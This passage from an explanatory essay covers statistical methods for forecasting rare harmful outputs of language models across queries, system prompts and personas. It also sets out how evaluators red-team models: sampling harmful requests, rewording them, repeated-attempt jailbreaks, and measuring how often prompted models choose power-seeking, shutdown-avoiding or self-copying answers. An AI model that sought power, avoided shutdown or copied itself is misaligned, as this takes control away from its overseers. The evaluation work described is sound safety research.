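which rises with $p$ and stretches out both ends of the scale. A probability of 0.1% scores about −1.9, 30% scores −0.2 and 99% scores 4.6.

Next, they take the ten highest scores in the test set and estimate what fraction $S$ of all queries would score above each one. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score corresponds to roughly one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest to one in 100. They fit a straight line through the ten points,

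$$\log S=a\psi+b,$$

and extend it. The score that one query in $N$ should exceed is then $-(\log N+b)/a$, which converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the largest of many draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and $\log S$ falls in almost a straight line in the Gumbel's upper tail. Whether a particular model's scores behave this way has to be tested on data.

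Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more, mostly on four Claude models. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to each entire test set, which lets typical queries largely determine the forecast for extreme ones. In a second set of experiments, they varied the system prompt instead of the query. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

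| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice among system prompts | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

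The Gumbel-tail method is more accurate in every row, most clearly when it forecasts how common bad inputs are. Those forecasts are still imprecise. An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72% of them were within a factor of ten. The method also errs more often in the safer direction, as it underestimated the highest probability among queries 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

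Most experiments on queries measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as one describing how to make chlorine gas, because a model can compute that in a single pass. This measure misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word, and the forecasts remained accurate.

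The system prompt experiments are the closest anyone has come to applying the method to personas. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 prompts from combinations of 21 domains, such as sales and medicine, and 15 tones, such as "patient" and "authoritative." They measured how likely the model was to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

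For single questions, the Gumbel-tail forecasts had an average error of 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecasts. But for summaries over ten questions, such as the mean, the errors were about equal, at 0.07 and 0.06 respectively. A persona's harmful output rate is also a mean over many requests, so the Gumbel-tail method may offer little advantage in forecasting it. The prompts also described ordinary assistants, not personas such as narcissists or warlords.

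### What a forecast for personas would need

A forecast needs an accurate score for each persona, which most persona studies can't provide. A persona with no failures in 380 requests has a measured rate of zero, so its logarithm is undefined. Repeated sampling would solve this, but it would take a very large number of responses.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate failure rates from fewer samples. They use activation steering to make an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a given answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched brute-force sampling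 with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders couldn't use it on a closed companion app.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. If persona descriptions are even a fraction as sensitive to wording, results from one description of a pirate are weak evidence about pirates in general, and a forecast would have to be based on a sample of wordings as well as characters.

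The tested personas must also be a large random sample of the population of interest. In Li and colleagues' panel, the ten highest scores would come from 42% of the personas, which is too large a share to represent the tail. On Llama-3.1-8B, fitting the line to those ten scores gives a forecast of about 78% for the worst of 1,000 similar personas, while fitting it to the five highest gives 67%. Neither forecast is very reliable, because Li and colleagues chose the personas for their traits rather than at random.

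Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, but a platform's mix of personas changes whenever users create characters or a new one becomes popular. On the hypothetical platform, a change in the personas' popularity alone raised the average failure rate from 0.40% to 1.0%, and no forecast based on the old mix would have predicted that increase.

Extrapolation can fail even if the mix never changes. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyzed the errors of the Gumbel-tail method. Some error comes from unavoidable chance, and some from a tail that is curved instead of straight. The forecast is also too low when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of input that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the common kind. The ten harmful personas on the invented platform are an extreme case.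 A panel that misses them contains 25 personas with a rate of 0.1%, and no line through those points would predict 30%.

This error also appears in real data. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply to a toxic user prompt with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the worst case was too low. They propose fine-tuning the model to make its tail easier to extrapolate, which cut the squared forecast error on these prompts to about a third. But the training needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kind, so using it for personas would require finding the dangerous ones first.

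A search might find high-failure personas more efficiently than random draws. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search in stages. They keep the prompts with the most severe results, generate similar ones, and repeat with a higher threshold. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of the final behavior, so three stages that each keep one prompt in ten reach a one-in-1,000 event. They used this method to study excessively long and repetitive outputs, not harmful ones. It would work for personas only if some had intermediate failure rates to guide the search. On the invented platform, no persona has a failure rate between 0.1% and 30%, so the early stages could not narrow the search.

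The estimates also changed substantially with the prompt distribution. A statement such as "one persona in 10,000 is dangerous" therefore means little unless it specifies the population of personas.

### Repeated attempts depend on the other tail

On the invented platform, the share of personas that fail at least once in $K$ attempts changes like this:

| Attempts per persona | Share that fail at least once | Part of that share due to the ten harmful personas | Share if all had the average rate |
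|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 75% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 50% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 2% | 98% |

The ten harmful personas account for most of the average failure rate for one attempt but hardly affect the result for 1,000 attempts. By then all ten have failed at least once, so the share of personas that have failed depends on how quickly the mild ones fail. If the ten failed 60% of the time instead of 30%, the average for one attempt would rise from 0.40% to 0.70%, but the figure for 1,000 attempts would stay at 64%.

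Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general rule in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to explain a puzzle in earlier studies of mathematics problems and jailbreaks. For a single prompt with success probability $p$, the chance that all $K$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^K$, which shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. But the average failure rate across a set of prompts often shrinks much more slowly, as a power law $K^{-b}$.

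The explanation is that the prompts have very different probabilities. If those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all $K$ attempts fail is

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^K\,dp=\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

After 99 attempts, 1% of the prompts would still be unbroken. If every prompt instead had a 50% chance of being broken on each attempt, practically none would remain unbroken. The unbroken prompts are those with probabilities close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law with exponent $b$ appears if the density of probabilities near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$ and, under mild conditions, only then.

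They call such distributions heavy-tailed, meaning the tail near zero. A power law in a repeated-attempt test therefore shows that some prompts or personas are exceptionally hard to break, not whether a few are exceptionally dangerous. Consistent with this, Llama 3 8B was the exception in their jailbreak data. Its attack success rate approached 100% faster than any power law. The attacks had broken it on every prompt within the sampling budget, so it had no group of very resistant prompts to slow the curve.

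In Angell and colleagues' data, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Ranking personas by this repeated-sampling test would mostly separate those that fail occasionally from those that almost never fail, and the worst ones would all be tied near 100%.

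### What a persona study should report

Researchers should publish the full panel of personas they tested, including the exact prompts and how they chose the personas, so that readers can judge whether the average applies beyond the panel. Even a randomly drawn panel can miss dangerous personas if it is small. If none of 25 randomly drawn personas is dangerous, up to 11% of the population they were drawn from could still be, at 95% confidence.

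A study should state how it weights personas, even if the weights are equal. To estimate the average failure rate that users encounter, researchers can sample personas in proportion to their traffic and take a plain average, because the sampling already accounts for the weights. Testing for the worst case requires a different set of personas.

The most important figures are the failure rate for each persona and the number of distinct requests and repeated responses behind it. With them, readers can reweight the average, calculate what share of the excess comes from the worst few personas, and check the published interval.

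The upper quantiles, such as the rates that 5% and 1% of personas exceed, show how bad the unusual personas are better than the average does, but estimating them requires a large panel. On the invented platform, the rate at the 95th percentile is still 0.1%, and the harmful personas appear only in the top 1%. In a panel of 24, the 95th percentile is roughly the second-highest rate and there is no meaningful 99th, so a small study should report its highest rates instead.

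Any interval meant to cover other personas needs clustered errors, with the number of personas stated next to it. Keller and colleagues recommend statistical models that also separate the variation between test items from inconsistency on the same item. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of their work, describes two reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. Scores varied more between questions on one task, while on the other the models were less consistent when they answered the same question again. A similar statistical model could separate the effects of personas, requests and repeated sampling. But these statistical models usually assume that the effects follow a bell curve, which would fit badly if most personas were nearly harmless and a few were very harmful. A plot of the individual rates would show that pattern, and Li and colleagues' tables contain the data needed to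 draw one.
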